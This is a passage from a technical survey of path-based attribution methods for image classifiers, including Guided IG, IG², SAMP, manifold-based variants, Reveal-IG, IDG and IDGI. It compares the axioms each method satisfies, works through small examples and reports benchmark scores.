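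For f = s + 4ns(1 − s), Guided IG works as intended. At the baseline, f has slope 0 in n and slope 1 in s, so n moves first and f doesn't change. Then s moves and the whole rise of 1 is attributed to it, so the background pixel n disappears from the map.

However, the same rule can also miss a pixel that matters. Let f = min(1, 3x₁ + x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and target (1, 1). Either pixel alone is enough for a full score, but the classifier is three times as sensitive to x₁. Guided IG therefore moves x₂ first, and because the score reaches 1 before x₁ moves, x₁ receives zero attribution.

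Anchor points limit how far the Guided IG path can move from the straight line. They divide the line into equal segments, and Guided IG runs separately within each one, so the path has to return to the line at every anchor.

| Path for min(1, 3x₁ + x₂) | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0 | 1 |
| Guided IG, one anchor | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Guided IG, three anchors | 0.75 | 0.25 |
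| Straight line (IG) | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Guided IG still divides f(x) − f(x′) among the pixels, and each pixel moves only towards its target value. Completeness, both parts of sensitivity and implementation invariance hold, and Kapishnikov and colleagues also prove symmetry preservation. Linearity fails, as adding g = 4x₂ to f shows. f gives x₁ and x₂ the shares 0 and 1, and g gives them 0 and 4, so linearity requires 0 and 5 for f + g. But the slopes of f + g at the baseline are 3 and 5, so x₁ now moves first, and the shares are 1 and 4.

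The main experiment again compared maps with human annotations, using a black baseline:

| Method | ImageNet, Inception | Open Images, ResNet | Retinas (165 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Plain gradient | 0.634 | 0.505 | 0.801 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

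On retinal images, Guided IG without anchors does worse than an edge detector that doesn't use the classifier. This may be because a diseased eye can have many small lesions. If the classifier needs only some of them, a path that delays changing the pixels with the steepest gradients can shift credit from those pixels to weaker ones. Kapishnikov and colleagues don't test this explanation, but adding anchors, which keep the path near the straight line, raises the score above IG's.

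The problem is subtler in photographs. Another test in the same paper reveals the highest-ranked regions of an image and measures how quickly the classifier regains its confidence, without using annotations. On Open Images, with black and white baselines, Guided IG without anchors scored 0.634 on this test, below IG's 0.694, but scored 0.625 on agreement with the annotations, above IG's 0.572. Its maps matched people's idea of the object better but located less of what the classifier needed. With 20 anchors, Guided IG scored 0.701 on the confidence test, slightly above IG.

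Singhi and Kumari's rerun supports this caution. On a related test that tracks accuracy instead of confidence, Guided IG scored below IG on all ten networks, although it had the better insertion score on eight. They also found that a GPU and a CPU produced very different Guided IG maps for the same image. A tiny difference in slope can change which pixels move first, and every later step then differs. When using Guided IG, it therefore helps to run plain IG from the same baseline as well. If a region is bright on the IG map and blank on the guided one, the guided path may only have delayed changing those pixels until the score was flat.

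### Paths that end in another class

Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), which Deng Pan, Xin Li and Dongxiao Zhu introduced in 2021, starts at the target and lets the classifier choose both the path and its endpoint. *AI-Compass* (2024) gives the motive as the difficulty of finding a reference image that suits every model. Wang and colleagues describe the procedure, which goes as follows:

1. Pick a class other than the predicted one at random.
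2. Change the image in small steps along the steepest route towards that class.
3. Add up the gradients of the explained class along the way.
4. Stop when the classifier changes its answer or the steps run out.
5. Repeat for several other classes and average the maps.

The final image is an adversarial example, which may look just like the target to a person. The attributions for one run sum to the drop in score from the target to that image, apart from numerical error. This total differs from the one IG divides, because the final image need not leave out anything in the target.

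IG², by Zhuo and Ge (2024), replaces the random class with a real image of another class, the reference. Let D be the distance between the network's activations for the current image and for the reference, measured in the layer just before the output. Starting from the target, IG² repeatedly steps in the direction that reduces D fastest. The last image it reaches becomes the baseline, which Zhuo and Ge call GradCF, and the steps in reverse order form the path. The attribution is

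IG²ᵢ = Σⱼ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γⱼ) × ∂D/∂xᵢ(γⱼ) × η/Wⱼ

where γⱼ is the image at step j, η is the step size and Wⱼ is the length of the gradient of D. The "2" in the name refers to the two gradients in the product.

In this formula, the slope of D replaces the pixel's distance from a fixed baseline, which changes the ranking of pixels. Suppose a logit has slopes of 2 and 1 for two pixels of brightness 0.1 and 0.8. With a black baseline, IG gives them attributions of 0.2 and 0.8. If the steepest route to the other class is directly opposite the logit's gradient, their IG² attributions are proportional to the squared slopes, as with UNI, so their ratio is 4 to 1.

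Using GradCF as the baseline helps with dark objects. In Zhuo and Ge's example of a black-coated Doberman, a black baseline misses the dark parts of the dog, while the difference between the photograph and GradCF covers its body. But the resulting map shows which edits to the image most efficiently change the classifier's response.

AGI and IG² both satisfy sensitivity(b), because an input with no effect has slope 0 everywhere, and both satisfy completeness relative to the endpoint they find. Kim and colleagues note that neither method is guaranteed to preserve geometric symmetry. IG² may also violate implementation invariance, because it uses the network's internal activations. Multiplying one activation in the last hidden layer by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but it changes D, and therefore the path and the map.

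Zhuo and Ge tested IG² on photographs, handwritten digits, text questions, faces and defects in silicon wafers, and reported better attributions than earlier methods. Kim and colleagues' rerun gave much more varied results. On ImageNet with VGG16, IG² scored 0.305 for insertion minus deletion, AGI 0.226 and IG 0.240. On flower photographs with ResNet18, IG² scored 0.019 and AGI 0.014, hardly better than a random ranking, while IG scored 0.177. One possible reason is that Kim and colleagues used the same step size and number of steps for every dataset, and these settings determine how far the paths extend.

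### Concentrating the credit

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* that a path should concentrate credit on the essential pixels. Their Salient Manipulation Path (SAMP) is therefore meant to maximize the variance of the attributions. For three pixels whose attributions total 1, values of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have a higher variance than 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. But variance is an imperfect measure of clarity. Values of 2, −1 and 0 would rank above both, although the −1 only offsets half of the 2.

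Comparing all orders of pixels is impossible, so SAMP is greedy. On the way from baseline to target, it works like this:

1. For each pixel that hasn't moved, multiply its slope by its distance from the target value.
2. Move the group of pixels with the largest products.
3. Add slope times movement to their attributions, and repeat.

Zhang and colleagues justify choosing one group at a time by modeling the running total of attributions as a random walk, which assumes that single attributions are almost independent when there are many pixels. This assumption fails when evidence is redundant, since crediting one of a dog's ears leaves less credit for the other. For min(1, 3x₁ + x₂), SAMP moves x₁ first and gives it the whole score, while Guided IG without anchors gives the whole score to x₂.

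Moving a pixel all the way in one step approximates the integral too coarsely, so an improved version, SAMP++, caps the size of each step. It also averages the current gradient with earlier ones, which adds an error that shrinks only as the steps get smaller. With small enough steps, completeness and sensitivity(b) hold. Linearity fails, as in Guided IG, because the classifier determines the order in which pixels change.

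On 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, SAMP++ had a deletion area of 0.145 and an insertion area of 1.116. IG had 0.197 and 0.725, and Guided IG had 0.167 and 0.699. (The plotted score can exceed 1 here, so the areas can too.) This looks like a large improvement, but on its way to the target SAMP restores the pixels that promise to raise the score most, which is very nearly what an insertion test rewards. The full method also walks from the target to the baseline and adds the two maps. Zhang and colleagues tried each direction separately:

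| Direction of the path | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Target to baseline only | 0.108 | 0.659 |
| Baseline to target only | 0.199 | 1.330 |
| Both | 0.159 | 1.056 |

Each direction does very well on the test it imitates and slightly worse than IG on the other. The objection that the method builds in the wanted result is right here, because both directions describe the same classifier and photographs, and a faithful ranking shouldn't depend this much on which way the path runs. Adding the two maps hides their disagreement but doesn't resolve it. SAMP does less well in Kim and colleagues' rerun, scoring 0.288 on ImageNet with ResNet18, below both Blur IG and Spectral IG. It took about 12 seconds per image, against 1.2 for Spectral IG.

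A test by Kapishnikov and colleagues has a similar flaw. They trace a path from a photograph through two random points and back. Each pixel's average attribution over all such paths is zero, so they count any nonzero attribution as an error. On Inception, Guided IG's mean squared error was about a quarter of IG's. But Guided IG chooses steps that keep the gradient times the change in pixel value small, which usually brings attributions closer to zero whether or not the method divides them correctly among the pixels.

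### The path of least change in output

Geodesic IG, from *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), replaces the greedy choice of pixels with a measure of distance between images. It integrates gradients along a geodesic, the shortest path under this measure. The measure comes from the classifier's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. The more a small step changes the outputs, the longer that step is.

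The endpoints are the same as for IG, so the attributions still sum to f(x) − f(x′), and inputs that have no effect get zero. Implementation invariance holds as long as the rule for choosing the path uses only the classifier's outputs. Linearity doesn't hold in general, because each classifier has its own geodesics.

The paper also proposes a stronger version of completeness that rules out cancellation between positive and negative attributions. It claims to prove that Geodesic IG is the only path method with this property. The property would directly address the pairs of +0.07 and −0.07 that make maps speckled.

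Small examples suggest that the property can't determine the choice of path by itself. If the Jacobian covers only the class score, the length of a path is the total amount by which the score rises and falls along it, so every path on which the score never reverses is a shortest path. For min(1, 3x₁ + x₂), these include the straight line, both greedy paths and all the anchored ones. None of them involves cancellation, yet x₁'s share ranges from 0 to 1, so a further rule is needed to choose between them. Including the other classes' scores in the Jacobian would break some of these ties, but it would also let those classes influence the explanation.

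For other classifiers, cancellation is unavoidable. The beetle classifier f = l − b is linear, so its attributions are the same on every path. Against a white baseline, the beetle gets 1 and the leaf gets −0.1. Their absolute values add up to 1.1, but the score rises by only 0.9. If the property requires these totals to match, no path can satisfy it here. The negative value is correct, because darkening the leaf from white lowers the score.

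## Paths through plausible images and through distributions

Straight, blurred, spectral and guided paths all pass through off-distribution images, where the classifier's gradients may show little about how it treats photographs. Several methods therefore use a generative model to keep the path close to plausible images. Reveal-IG (2026) instead replaces each image on the path with a distribution of images.

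### The off-distribution argument

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), the team that developed Spectral IG, set out the argument in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*. It has three premises:

1. Natural images lie on or near a thin, curved surface (a manifold) in the space of all possible pixel arrays. Almost every array away from this surface looks like static.
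2. The usual paths leave the surface.
3. Gradients are unreliable away from the surface, because training gives the classifier no examples there.

If all three hold, a path integral adds unreliable gradients to the map. *Denoising Diffusion Path* (2024) also objects that the intermediate images often diverge from the training data. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) relies on a similar premise in arguing that blanking out pixels in tests can distort the classifier's behaviour.

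How far a path strays from plausible images depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, the image halfway along the straight line is the same photograph at half brightness, and training for some classifiers includes randomly darkened photographs. If the baseline is another photograph, the halfway image is a double exposure of the two, which looks much less like an ordinary photograph.

The third premise is the easiest to dispute. A classifier returns a definite score for every array of numbers, although Kim and colleagues describe its behaviour off the surface as undefined. If it reacts strongly to half-faded hair, that reaction is part of its behaviour, and the gradients along the path account exactly for the change in score. Leaving out such reactions could hide a real weakness, since a faulty camera can also produce images unlike the training data.

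Which side is right depends on the question. Asking why a photograph scores higher than a black image already involves an implausible comparison, and the classifier's behaviour on the images between the two is relevant. There is good reason to prefer plausible intermediate images when asking what the classifier uses in ordinary photographs.

Even a plausible path solves only part of the problem, because the gradient at each point on it still includes implausible directions. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have equal brightness in every natural image, and the classifier computes f = x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂). The second term is 0 on all natural images, so training on them need not remove it. A path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) that keeps x₁ = x₂ never leaves the surface of natural images, but the slopes along it are 101 and −100. The attributions are therefore also 101 and −100, although the score rises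 by only 1. Each slope measures the effect of changing one pixel alone, which does leave the surface.

### From a latent code back to pixels

Most of these methods use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks called an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, its latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. In *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) compress colour images of 192 × 192 pixels, or 110,592 numbers, into codes of 9,216 numbers.

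Enhanced IG, which Jha and colleagues published in 2020 with a case study from genetics, follows a straight line between the codes of the baseline and the target. Decoding the points on this line gives a curved path through images. Manifold IG also lets the path bend in the latent space:

1. Encode the baseline and the target, and space intermediate codes evenly on the line between them.
2. Decode every code, and add up the squared pixel differences between successive images.
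3. Shift the intermediate codes to reduce this sum, and repeat until it settles or 300 rounds have passed.

The result approximates the shortest path that passes only through images the decoder can produce. Unlike Geodesic IG, Manifold IG measures distance by changes in the pixels, without using the classifier.

To get back to pixels, Manifold IG applies the usual path integral to the decoded images. With g for the decoder and z(t) for the code at position t, the attribution is

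Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(g(z(t))) × dgᵢ(z(t))/dt dt

In practice, software multiplies the slope of the score with respect to each pixel by that pixel's change from one decoded image to the next, then adds up the products to get the pixel's attribution. The attributions sum to the difference in score between the two decoded endpoints.

The decoder affects how much credit each pixel gets. For example, if a decoder turns a single number t into two pixels, x₁ = t and x₂ = t², and f = x₁x₂, then as t goes from 0 to 1, x₁ gets ⅓ of the credit and x₂ gets ⅔. The straight line gives each ½. The second pixel gets more on the decoder's path because it increases later. In one of Zaher and colleagues' examples, the area around a dog's nose appears first. A different VAE might start with the ears, which could change the attribution map even if the classifier stayed the same.

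Latent IG comes from MedXGAN, a method for explaining medical classifiers. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator is trained to produce images that a second network misclassifies as real. According to *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024), MedXGAN edits the target into a plausible image with a class score near 0 and uses that image as the baseline. The baseline could then be a scan without the disease instead of a black rectangle, so that both ends of the path are plausible.

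Sobieski and Biecek give this formula for Latent IG, where x¹ to xᵐ are the decoded images:

LIGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(xᵏ)

It multiplies the average slope by the pixel's total change, which is correct only if the pixel changes at a constant rate, and decoded pixels generally don't. For the decoder with x₁ = t and x₂ = t², the average slopes are ⅓ and ½, so the attributions sum to ⅚ although the score rises by 1. Manifold IG restores completeness by multiplying each slope by the pixel's change in that step.

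Sobieski and Biecek replace the GAN with a diffusion autoencoder, which represents an image as a short code, typically 512 numbers, and a noise array as large as the image. They keep the noise fixed and change only the code. To find a direction that changes the classifier's decision, they decode many slightly altered versions of one image's code, record the classifier's outputs, and fit a small network that predicts these outputs from the codes. The network's gradient gives the direction, which can also change the decision on other images. The search for a baseline therefore needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients.

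*Denoising Diffusion Path* uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images in small steps. The path consists of straight segments, and the model denoises the image along the way.

### Guided IG in latent space

Enhanced IG and Manifold IG don't use the classifier to choose a path. Guided IG does, but it doesn't check whether the images along the path are plausible. It moves only the pixels with the smallest slopes at each step, so it can brighten one pixel and leave its neighbour dark, although neighbouring pixels in photographs usually change together. Kim and colleagues prove that such a step, if it starts on the surface of natural images, leaves that surface when it points away strongly enough relative to the surface's curvature.

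Their method, Manifold-Aligned Guided IG, applies the same rule to the latent code:

1. Start at the baseline's code and decode it.
2. Compute how steeply the class score responds to each number in the code, by passing the gradient back through the decoder.
3. Move the numbers with the smallest slopes, for example the lowest 10%, part of the way towards the target's code.
4. Decode the new code and repeat.
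5. Multiply each pixel's slope by its change between successive images, and add up the products.

Changing one latent number usually changes many pixels together, so the intermediate images should look less speckled than Guided IG's. To check this, Kim and colleagues used LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, on 100 ImageNet photographs. The images on the new path were closer to the target than Guided IG's throughout. However, a path that jumped straight to a faint double exposure of the target could also score well, even though such an image isn't plausible. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that LPIPS doesn't directly measure distance from the surface.

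### Where the generator's errors enter

The theory behind Manifold-Aligned Guided IG assumes a perfect autoencoder, one that reproduces every natural image exactly and decodes every code to a natural image. Real VAEs do neither, and the errors enter at several points.

Zaher and colleagues found that their VAEs couldn't reproduce a plain black or white baseline, so they added black and white images to the training data. The VAEs can then reproduce these baselines, but the baselines still aren't natural images, so a path from a black image to a photograph of a dog starts away from photographs of dogs, whatever space it runs through.

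Zaher and colleagues trained their classifiers on the VAE's reconstructions instead of the original photographs. Decoded images therefore resemble the classifiers' training data, which helps the method. But most users want to explain a classifier trained on photographs, which may not contain the blur and other artefacts that the decoder produces.

Manifold-Aligned Guided IG works with existing classifiers and uses the real baseline and the real target as the ends of the path. The attributions therefore sum to f(x) − f(x′), apart from numerical error. The decoded images in between don't exactly match the real images at the ends, so the first and last steps cover the remaining difference. If a pixel has brightness 0.80 in the photograph and 0.74 in the last decoded image, and the gradient for that pixel at the decoded image is 2, the last step adds 0.12 to its attribution. This amount comes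 from a single gradient and partly reflects the VAE's reconstruction error.

If reconstruction errors were the main obstacle, more accurate VAEs would give better maps. Kim and colleagues compared four of them on ImageNet with ResNet18, scoring the maps by insertion area minus deletion area:

| VAE taken from | Mean squared reconstruction error | Score of the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 0.0025 | 0.233 |
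| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.0028 | 0.264 |
| MAR | 0.0034 | 0.263 |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 0.0035 | 0.254 |

The most accurate VAE gave the worst maps. Over all datasets and classifiers, the correlation between reconstruction error and score averaged 0.41, which, taken at face value, means that larger errors went with better maps. Kim and colleagues suggest that a match between the VAE's training data and the images being explained matters more than accurate reconstruction. MAR's VAE, for instance, was trained on ImageNet itself.

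### Does plausibility improve the maps?

The same paper reran the older latent methods alongside IG and Guided IG. These are the ImageNet scores, again insertion minus deletion:

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.136 | 0.247 | 0.202 |
| Enhanced IG | 0.133 | 0.244 | 0.194 |
| Manifold IG | 0.152 | 0.217 | 0.160 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.284 | 0.277 |
| Manifold-Aligned Guided IG | 0.271 | 0.326 | 0.328 |

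Including pets and flowers, the comparison covers nine dataset-classifier pairs. Enhanced IG scored below plain IG on all nine, and Manifold IG scored below plain IG on eight. Manifold-Aligned Guided IG beat Guided IG on all nine and had the best score of any path method on every pair except pets with VGG16, where IG² did better.

These results are hard to reconcile with the simple form of the off-distribution argument. If implausible images were the main source of bad maps, decoding the path should have helped by itself, but it mostly didn't. It helped when combined with guidance, perhaps because the guided rule works better when whole groups of related pixels move than when scattered ones do.

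Zaher and colleagues report much better results for Manifold IG, but under different conditions. They measured infidelity, the mean squared difference between the actual change in score when noise is added to the image and the change predicted from the attribution map. On pet photographs, infidelity was 1.86 for Manifold IG and 7.65 for IG. Their classifiers were trained on reconstructions, which could explain part of the disagreement.

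Plausible paths may also appeal because their maps look good. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient Based Explanations*, studied handwritten characters, small photographs, chest X-rays and retinal images. They found that the more closely a map follows the directions in which natural images vary, the better it tends to match human perception. This result is about how maps look to people, not what the classifier uses.

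### Reveal-IG: a path of distributions

In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) present Reveal-IG, a method in which each point on the path is a probability distribution over images, called a probe, rather than a single image. The path starts with a broad probe that contains almost no information about the target and ends with a narrow one around it. Another method, *FRInGe* (2026), also moves IG into a space of distributions.

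For images, the probe gives each colour value of each pixel an independent Gaussian distribution with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. With ImageNet's colour values scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the path starts at μᵢ = 0 and σᵢ = 1 and ends at μᵢ = xᵢ and σᵢ = 0.25. This final standard deviation is roughly 6% of the full brightness range, enough to leave visible grain.

The method doesn't integrate the score of any single image. It integrates the expected score G, the average of f over all images drawn from the probe. The fundamental theorem of calculus applies to G just as it does to f. Each colour value now has two numbers that change along the path, its mean and its variance, so its attribution has two terms:

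aᵢ = ∫₀¹ [∂G/∂μᵢ × dμᵢ/dt + ∂G/∂ℓᵢ × dℓᵢ/dt] dt, where ℓᵢ = log σᵢ²

The mean term resembles IG, except that it averages the slope over many noisy images. The variance term measures how the expected score changes as the classifier's input becomes less uncertain. For a Gaussian, the slope of G with respect to the variance is half the average second derivative of f, so this term contributes only when the score is nonlinear.

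Consider a classifier with one input and f = x². The expected score is μ² + σ², which starts at 0 + 1 = 1. The variance falls from 1 to 0.0625, so the variance term is −0.94 for every target:

| Target x | Mean term | Variance term | Reveal-IG | IG, baseline 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.94 | −0.94 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.94 | 3.06 | 4 |

IG always gives zero attribution to an input that equals its baseline value, but Reveal-IG can give it a nonzero attribution. In the top row, Reveal-IG gives such an input −0.94, because revealing that the input is 0 rules out the extreme values that would have scored higher.

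Completeness holds only for the expected score. With target 1, the noisy copies score 1.0625 on average, so the attribution is 1.0625 − 1 = 0.0625. The target itself scores 1. A smaller final σ narrows this gap, but Murphy and Shrestha report that the maps lose focus when σ is below about ⅛. They also tried an adaptive version that picks the largest σ that keeps the expected logit at 95% or more of its value on the clean image. Linearity holds for the expected scores when σ is fixed, because the path then doesn't depend on the classifier, but it doesn't hold for the adaptive version.

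Reveal-IG reduces the dependence on a single line of images, but it doesn't make the images on the path plausible. The noise in each pixel is independent, so the broadest probes produce pure static. Murphy and Shrestha list the missing correlations between pixels as a limitation.

### Shadows in two dimensions

Murphy and Shrestha apply several methods to functions of two inputs to show why a single line can mislead. Completeness fixes the sum of the two attributions, so they plot the difference, a₁ − a₂, for every possible target. On the IG plots, a small feature near the baseline leaves long streaks, which they call shadows, running outwards across distant targets.

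A calculation shows how a shadow arises. Let the baseline be (0, 0) and the target (1, 1), and let the score be 0 except for a Gaussian bump of height 1 and width 0.1, centred at (0.57, 0.43). The straight path from baseline to target passes just beside the peak, and the score is practically 0 at both ends. The rise and fall in the score along the path cancel out. But the part of the gradient perpendicular to the path always points towards higher x₁ and lower x₂, so its contributions add up. IG gives x₁ about +0.76 and x₂ about −0.76. Moving the bump to the other side of the path, to (0.43, 0.57), reverses the signs.

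In Murphy and Shrestha's version of this test, a bump circles the origin while the target stays at (1, 1). IG's attributions change substantially when the bump crosses IG's straight-line path, even though the bump never comes near the target. Reveal-IG's attributions also change, but less, because its broad early probes average the bump with its surroundings.

IG's answer reflects a real change in the score along the line, but hardly anyone who asks about the target wants an answer that depends on whether a distant bump lies slightly to the left or right of that line. This sensitivity is a better argument against relying on one path than the claim that behaviour off the data is undefined, because it applies even when every image on the line is plausible.

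Another diagnostic compares Reveal-IG with SHAP, which reveals each input all at once. On a pattern of concentric rings, where the score depends only on distance from the centre, SHAP's attributions contain extra structure aligned with the two axes. When Murphy and Shrestha split each reveal into smaller steps, this structure faded towards the level that remains in Reveal-IG.

### Early and late attribution, and the cost

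Murphy and Shrestha also measured where along the path each method collects its attributions, averaged over 100 ImageNet photographs. IG, Guided IG and Blur IG collect most of theirs early, while the image is still far from the target. Expected Gradients spreads its attributions almost evenly, and Reveal-IG collects most of them late. Murphy and Shrestha consider late attribution more appropriate because by then the probe is informative about the target.

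The measurement doesn't show that late attribution is better. On the straight line, the class score often rises mostly near the start, so a complete method has to assign much of the credit there. Late attribution also risks saturation, as happens with the plain gradient. Reveal-IG may avoid this because its final probe still contains noise, which can move the input out of the flat region around the clean photograph.

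Reveal-IG takes about 1.1 seconds per image on a ResNet-50, compared with 165 milliseconds for IG with the same 50 steps, because it draws ten noisy images at each step. Completeness is also harder to check, because both ends of the path are averages that the user has to estimate from many noisy images.

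## Which parts of the path should count

A path determines which images the classifier processes between baseline and target. How much each image counts towards the map is a separate choice, and most weightings work on any of the paths described so far. IG weights all parts of the straight line equally, whether the score is still rising there or has already levelled off.

### How much attribution comes from the flat stretch

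*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* measured this by splitting the path at α*, the first position at which the logit has completed 90% of its rise. Left IG integrates from the baseline to α* and Right IG from α* to the target, so the two maps add up to IG. By completeness, the attributions in Left IG sum to 90% of the rise and those in Right IG to 10%.

Single attributions in Right IG can still be large, because positive and negative ones cancel in the sum. The study compared the two maps on 2,500 ImageNet photographs, with an all-zero baseline and 200 steps:

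| Network | Average α* | Size of Right IG ÷ size of Left IG | Similarity, left and right | Similarity, right and full IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.54 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.82 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.82 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

(Size is the sum of the absolute attributions. Similarity is the cosine, which is 1 for proportional maps and 0 for unrelated ones.)

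On Inception-v3, the last tenth of the rise produces about two and a half times as much attribution, ignoring signs, as the first nine tenths. Even the last 1% produces 1.6 times as much as the first 99%. The full IG map therefore mostly resembles Right IG, which looks noisier.

Length explains part of this. On Inception-v3, the flat stretch is on average 2.6 times as long as the steep one, close to the ratio of their attributions. But on VGG-19, the two stretches are about equally long, and the flat one still produces 1.8 times as much attribution.

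The proposed remedy is to drop Right IG. To test this, the study removed pixels from the top of each ranking, then from the bottom, and measured the area between the two score curves. A larger area means a better ranking. On Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 for Left IG, 0.249 for full IG and 0.157 for Right IG. The order was the same on the other two networks. Left IG also changed least when the photographs changed slightly. Its lead over full IG is modest, and the poor result for Right IG is more convincing evidence for dropping it.

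Truncation changes what the map explains. Left IG is identical to ordinary IG with the faded image at α* as its target. For Inception-v3, that image is on average only 28% of the way from the baseline to the photograph, so Left IG omits evidence that the classifier picks up only in a clearer image. The study recommends plotting the score and the gradients along the path, and comparing Left IG with the full map if the flat stretch contributes a lot.

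### Weighting gradients by the rise in the score

Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG), the method of Walker and colleagues, replaces the cut-off with a continuous weight. It multiplies each gradient by the rate at which the score is changing at that point:

IDGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ × df/dα dα

Both derivatives are taken at the image x′ + α(x − x′). Where the score is flat, df/dα is 0 and the gradient contributes nothing. Walker and colleagues present it as an axiom that a point on the path should contribute if and only if the score is changing there.

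The axiom is open to dispute, because pixels can have effects that cancel out and leave the score flat. Suppose that over the second half of the path a dog's outline adds 0.3 to the score and the texture of its coat subtracts 0.3. The classifier has switched from one kind of evidence to another. Over this stretch, IG attributes +0.3 to the outline and −0.3 to the texture, while IDG attributes nothing to either.

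IDG also does not satisfy completeness. Its attributions sum to ∫(df/dα)² dα, which depends on how steeply the score rises. If the score rises by 1 at an even rate, the total is 1 when the rise is spread over the whole path and 10 when it is confined to a tenth of it. A falling score reverses the signs. For f = −x, with x going from 0 to 1, IG gives −1 and IDG gives +1.

Walker and colleagues claim that IDG shares IG's axioms as long as the score never falls. The saturation example meets this condition, yet IDG gives x an attribution of 2 for a rise of 1. Their proof parameterizes the path by the score instead of by α, which cancels the extra factor, and then treats the result as an ordinary IG integral. But IG's formula requires the pixels to change at a constant rate, and under the new parameterization they no longer do. IDG values can rank the pixels of one image, but they aren't shares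 of its score.

The steep stretch is often short, so Walker and colleagues place their points where the logit grows. In one example, 31 of 50 points land in the first fifth of the path, where the logit climbs from 0 to 7.2. In an ablation on ResNet101, the weighting alone improved the deletion score from IG's 0.167 to 0.135, and placing the points this way brought it to 0.110.

The main experiment used five photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with 50 gradient points and a black baseline for IG, Left IG and IDG:

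| Method | ResNet101, insertion | ResNet101, deletion | ResNeXt, insertion | ResNeXt, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.498 | 0.181 | 0.276 | 0.101 |
| Left IG | 0.535 | 0.148 | 0.299 | 0.078 |
| Guided IG | 0.547 | 0.155 | 0.296 | 0.082 |
| AGI | 0.561 | 0.172 | 0.307 | 0.104 |
| IDG | 0.592 | 0.108 | 0.324 | 0.068 |

IDG came first in all twelve comparisons (four tests on each of three networks). Left IG also beat IG in all twelve, which supports the 2020 finding with results from newer networks. Gradients from the flat stretch therefore seem to make rankings worse, regardless of one's view of the axiom.

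### Dividing up each change in score

IDG rescales whole gradients, and its total drifts away from the rise in the score. One can instead keep the actual change in score at each step, δf, and vary only how the pixels share it:

Aᵢ = Σₖ wᵢ(k) × δf(k)

Here k is the step number, and the weights within each step sum to 1. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) uses this form to compare methods and describes IG's weights as approximately proportional to the gradient. More exactly, a pixel's weight in IG is its slope times its movement, divided by the sum of these products over all pixels, and it can be negative or greater than 1.

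Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, make the weights proportional to the squared gradients:

wᵢ = gᵢ² / Σⱼ gⱼ²

Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI) splits each step along the path into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. For a small step, only the part along the gradient changes the score, so Yang and colleagues leave out the other part, which they call the noise direction.

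If the gradient at a step is (3, −1) and both pixels brighten by 0.1, the score changes by 3 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.2.

| Part of the movement | Change in the two pixels | Contribution of pixel 1 | Contribution of pixel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the gradient (IDGI) | 0.06, −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| At right angles | 0.04, 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Whole step (IG) | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

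The second pixel brightened, which lowered the score by 0.1. In the top row it darkens by 0.02 instead, which raises the score, so the pixel now counts as weak evidence for the class rather than evidence against it. The part that IDGI leaves out sums to zero over the whole image, but it contains the second pixel's entire negative effect.

In exchange, IDGI limits the influence of flat stretches without breaking completeness. Its weights are never negative and sum to 1, so the absolute values of the contributions in a step add up to |δf|. If the score never falls along the path, the last tenth of the rise can produce only a tenth of the attribution, whereas with IG on Inception-v3 it produced more than twice as much as the rest of the rise.

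The formula no longer includes the pixels' movement, which also changes the attributions in the beetle example from the discussion of baselines. In that example f = l − b, and with a black baseline only the leaf pixel changes, so IG gives it the whole 0.9. IDGI uses the squares of the slopes, which are equal for −1 and 1, so it gives the beetle and the leaf 0.45 each. The beetle now gets some credit, but that credit is half of the rise in f, even though the beetle pixel never changed.

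IDGI needs only the points on a path, so Yang and colleagues applied it to IG, Guided IG and Blur IG. Every score improved for all three methods on all eleven ImageNet networks. On InceptionV3, for instance, the insertion score rose from 0.348 to 0.478 for IG, from 0.368 to 0.460 for Guided IG and from 0.305 to 0.446 for Blur IG. Singhi and Kumari reran the comparison on ten networks and confirmed most of the gains.

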